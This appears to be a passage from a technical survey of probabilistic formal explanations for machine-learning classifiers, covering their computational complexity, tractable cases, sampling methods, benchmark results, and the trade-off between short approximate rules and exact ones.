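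This theorem assumes that no algorithm solves SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, in quasi-polynomial time, such as n^(log n). The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP but weaker than the exponential-time hypothesis, since the fastest SAT algorithm could take less than exponential time but more than quasi-polynomial time.

For larger models, even measuring the precision of one set is hard, because it requires counting completions. According to Arenas and colleagues, deciding whether a δ-sufficient subset of a given size exists for a logical formula is complete for NP^PP, a class that combines a search with a count and probably lies well beyond NP. Replacing the full domain with a dataset makes the counting trivial, but Bassan and colleagues prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that the search stays hard. For neural networks and tree ensembles, finding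 an irreducible subset is still NP-hard, and no polynomial-time method can come within any bounded factor of the smallest size unless P = NP. The approximation result holds even for a dataset with one row. If that row supplies the values of the omitted features, the precision is always 0 or 1, and the test is the baseline test.

### Where the search stays easy

Arenas and colleagues identify two kinds of tree that are easier to explain.

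**Trees with a bounded split number.** A tree's split number is the largest number of features, over all nodes, that appear both in the subtree rooted at that node and outside it. In the loan tree it is 1, because only the guarantor appears in two separate places. If the split number is at most a constant, finding a smallest subset or an irreducible one takes polynomial time. Working up from the leaves, the algorithm records the best precision each subtree can achieve for each subset size and each choice of which shared features to keep. When it joins two subtrees, their choices have to agree only on the few features they share.

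In a **monotone tree**, changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a positive decision negative. The loan tree is monotone because no applicant does worse for having savings. For such trees, the repeated deletion algorithm again finds an irreducible subset. Suppose a positive instance has a δ-sufficient set S with a smaller δ-sufficient set S′ inside it. If some feature in S but not in S′ has the value 0, dropping it cannot lower the precision. Otherwise all the extra features have the value 1, and any one of them can be dropped, because keeping the others cannot lower the precision below that of S′. In both cases a single feature can be dropped, so the algorithm does not stop at S. Finding a smallest subset remains hard for monotone trees, since the exact problem, with δ = 1, is already hard for them.

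Precision also becomes monotone if one explains a whole model instead of one decision. Bassan and colleagues average the precision of a set over all inputs. This average never falls when the set grows, because knowing more about an input makes its class, on average, easier to guess. In the three-feature example, fixing feature 1 lowers the precision for (1, 1, 1) from 0.625 to 0.5, but raises the average over all eight inputs from 0.53 to 0.56. Deletion therefore finds an irreducible set for the whole model. It takes polynomial time for trees with independent features and, if a dataset supplies the distribution, for any model that is quick to run. For δ below 1, however, this set may not be unique, and the number of irreducible sets for the whole model can grow in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n.

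### Linear classifiers with a flexible threshold

In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) give an example in which allowing a tiny chance of error shortens an explanation from 251 features to one. Their classifier has 1,000 yes/no features, a weight of 1,000 on the first and 1 on each of the others, and a threshold of 1,250. The instance has every feature equal to 1. An exactly sufficient subset needs feature 1 and any 250 others. But if feature 1 is fixed and the rest are random, about 500 of the remaining 999 will be 1, and the chance of getting fewer than 250 is below one in a million, so {1} is 0.999999-sufficient.

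Computing the smallest size for a given δ is still intractable for linear classifiers, under a standard assumption about counting problems, because a set's precision may be so close to δ that deciding which side it is on requires an exact count. Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore let their method use any δ* within ε of δ, as long as it returns a smallest subset for that δ*. They argue that a refused loan applicant who asked for a 95% explanation won't mind if it holds for 94.9997% of similar applicants, but will mind if it is much longer. A tiny change in δ can multiply the smallest size by nearly the square root of the number of features.

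The algorithm has three steps:

1. Pick δ* at random between δ − ε and δ + ε.
2. Score each feature by how much the instance's lead would shrink if that feature switched value. The score is negative if the feature counts against the decision.
3. Use binary search to find the smallest k for which the k highest-scoring features reach δ*, estimating each precision from random completions.

Step 2 uses the sorting method again. When every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, no set of k features has higher precision than the k with the highest scores. For example, with weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1), threshold 5 and instance (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), the scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Keeping features {1, 3} gives a precision of 7/8, and no other pair exceeds 5/8. An exact explanation needs features {1, 3, 4}.

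Choosing the threshold at random in step 1 makes sampling safe, because the threshold is then unlikely to fall within the sampling error of any precision that the search tests. With probability at least 1 − γ, the answer is a smallest δ*-sufficient subset, and the running time grows roughly in proportion to d/(ε²γ²) for d features. A bank that must not overstate its guarantee can centre the range slightly higher, so that δ* is never below the advertised δ.

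Subercaseaux and colleagues say that 500 features with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01 already require a lot of computation, and their formula gives more than a hundred million samples per test at those settings. The method also needs every feature to be equally likely to be 0 or 1. Otherwise, fixing a feature with a larger weight can give lower precision. Suppose a decision requires two features to be 1, with weights 3 and 2, and the first is 1 in 99% of inputs and the second in 50%. Fixing the first feature gives a precision of 50%, while fixing the second gives 99%.

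For linear classifiers with yes/no features, every locally minimal set is also irreducible, even if the features have different probabilities. The argument for monotone trees also applies here, because one can relabel the values of any feature with a negative weight.

### Naive Bayes and larger models

*On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* measures the precision exactly for two-class naive Bayes. It rounds the log-ratios to three decimal places, scales them to whole numbers and builds a table of how many combinations of values for the first k features reach each total. This takes pseudo-polynomial time, which means the time depends on the size of the numbers as well as the number of features. The program starts from an exact subset and tries to delete features, beginning with those that have the smallest losses.

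The paper's example adds a fifth radio station, with the same listening figures as station 1, to the earlier model of young and older listeners. For a listener who likes only stations 1 and 5, the exact subset is {1, 2, 5}. With δ = 0.85, the answer is {1, 5}. The margin is 9.25, and the losses for the freed stations 2, 3 and 4 are 5.90, 3.23 and 2.49. The prediction therefore changes only if all three take their worst values, which is one combination in eight, so the precision is 87.5%.

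That figure treats all eight combinations as equally likely, but a naive Bayes classifier contains its own estimates of how likely they are. Under the model, someone who likes stations 1 and 5 is almost certainly young, and young listeners rarely like the other three. With the model's probabilities, the precision of {1, 5} is 99.8%, so the pair passes a 95% threshold that it would fail under the uniform assumption.

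The next table gives average results for 200 predictions per dataset (81 for voting records) with δ = 0.95. The program shortened an explanation only if it had more than seven features.

| Dataset | Features, exact | Features, δ = 0.95 | Average precision | Explanations with at most seven features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.8 | 5.9 | 98.9% | 99% |
| Agaricus | 10.3 | 5.3 | 96.6% | 92% |
| Chess | 12.1 | 5.5 | 97.9% | 64% |
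| Mushroom | 10.7 | 5.1 | 96.5% | 90% |
| Vote | 5.3 | 5.3 | 99.9% | 100% |

Requiring explanations to hold for at least 95% of completions, rather than all of them, halved the length of the longest explanations on average and took under two seconds for each. On the chess data, more than a third of the explanations still had over seven features. The average precision in the table includes explanations that the program did not shorten, so the shortened ones were less precise than that average.

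For models without such a table, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva estimate the precision by sampling. About 18,400 random completions give an estimate within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whatever the number of features. On random forests with δ = 0.95, the average explanation shrank from 21.5 features to 2.9 for the Ionosphere data (34 features) and from 12.3 to 3.2 for German credit data. They also tested binarized neural networks, whose internal signals are limited to −1 and 1, on pairs of handwritten digits, using δ = 0.99 and a program that approximately counts solutions to logical formulas. Explanations for telling 0 from 8 fell from 28.8 pixels to 10.1, but took nearly six minutes on average, and 11 of the 100 attempts ran out of time. All these runs used deletion, which doesn't rule out a shorter explanation.

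### Anchors and the empty rule

Anchors is designed to give the same kind of guarantee using only sampling, with no model-specific mathematics. Fernandes and Rocha compared it, with a 95% target, to their exact method for linear classifiers that can abstain. On spam email, Anchors used an average of 1.24 features for ordinary predictions, while the smallest exact subsets averaged 28.20. On two other datasets, most Anchors rules had no conditions.

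| Dataset | Anchors, answered | Exact, answered | Anchors, abstained | Exact, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Card (29 features) | 0.19 | 15.76 | 7.56 | 17.33 |
| MNIST, 3 vs 8 (784) | 0.16 | 253.2 | 0.00 | 533.0 |

For the credit card data, Fernandes and Rocha blame the imbalance between the classes. If more than 95% of inputs get the same class, the empty rule meets the 95% precision target for every input in that class. It is then a correct output for Anchors, but it explains nothing. But only about nine of the test transactions led to an abstention, so a rule for these had to raise the precision from almost zero to 95%, which took several features.

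A fixed target therefore demands more of an explanation when the decision is rarer. If a bank approves 97% of payments, the empty set already meets a 95% target for an approval, while an explanation of a refusal must raise the precision from 3% to at least 95%. Reporting the precision of the empty set beside that of the explanation would show this difference. "96% of payments like this one are approved" may seem informative to a reader who doesn't know that the figure for all payments is 97%. Raising δ above the share of the common class would also rule out the empty set.

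The MNIST result needs another explanation, because 3s and 8s are about equally common. Fernandes and Rocha suggest that sampling struggles in high dimensions and that the search often falls back on a trivial rule. Their averages support this. They explained 41 images, including three abstentions. The rules for the other 38 averaged 0.16 features, or about six features in total, so at least 32 of them were empty. The rules for the three abstentions were empty too. Under one sampling distribution, the empty rule can reach 95% for only one class, so many of these rules must have missed that target unless Anchors sampled differently for different images. Those misses are failures of the search and are weak evidence about high-probability guarantees in general.

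### Usually right, and short

The case for the looser guarantee is that an explanation works only if someone can use it. Bassan and colleagues cite studies in which people predicted a model's decisions better from short sets of conditions than from a list of scores for every feature. A reader probably learns more about a random forest from a rule with three conditions that holds 96% of the time than from 21 conditions that always hold. But the studies didn't test this, because they compared conditions with scores, not short approximate rules with long exact ones.

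How much an approximate explanation misleads a reader depends on where its exceptions are. Suppose a lender says that 96% of applicants with an income above 30,000 are approved, and the other 4% are exactly those with a recent default. The statement is true, but it would badly mislead an applicant who has just defaulted. Two approximate rules can also match the same input and point to different classes, which cannot happen with exact subsets.

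A short rule, reported with its precision and the assumed distribution, is often the better choice for understanding how a model generally behaves. But an applicant contesting a refusal, or an engineer ruling out a dangerous case, needs to know whether their own case is an exception to the rule, which they cannot determine from its precision.
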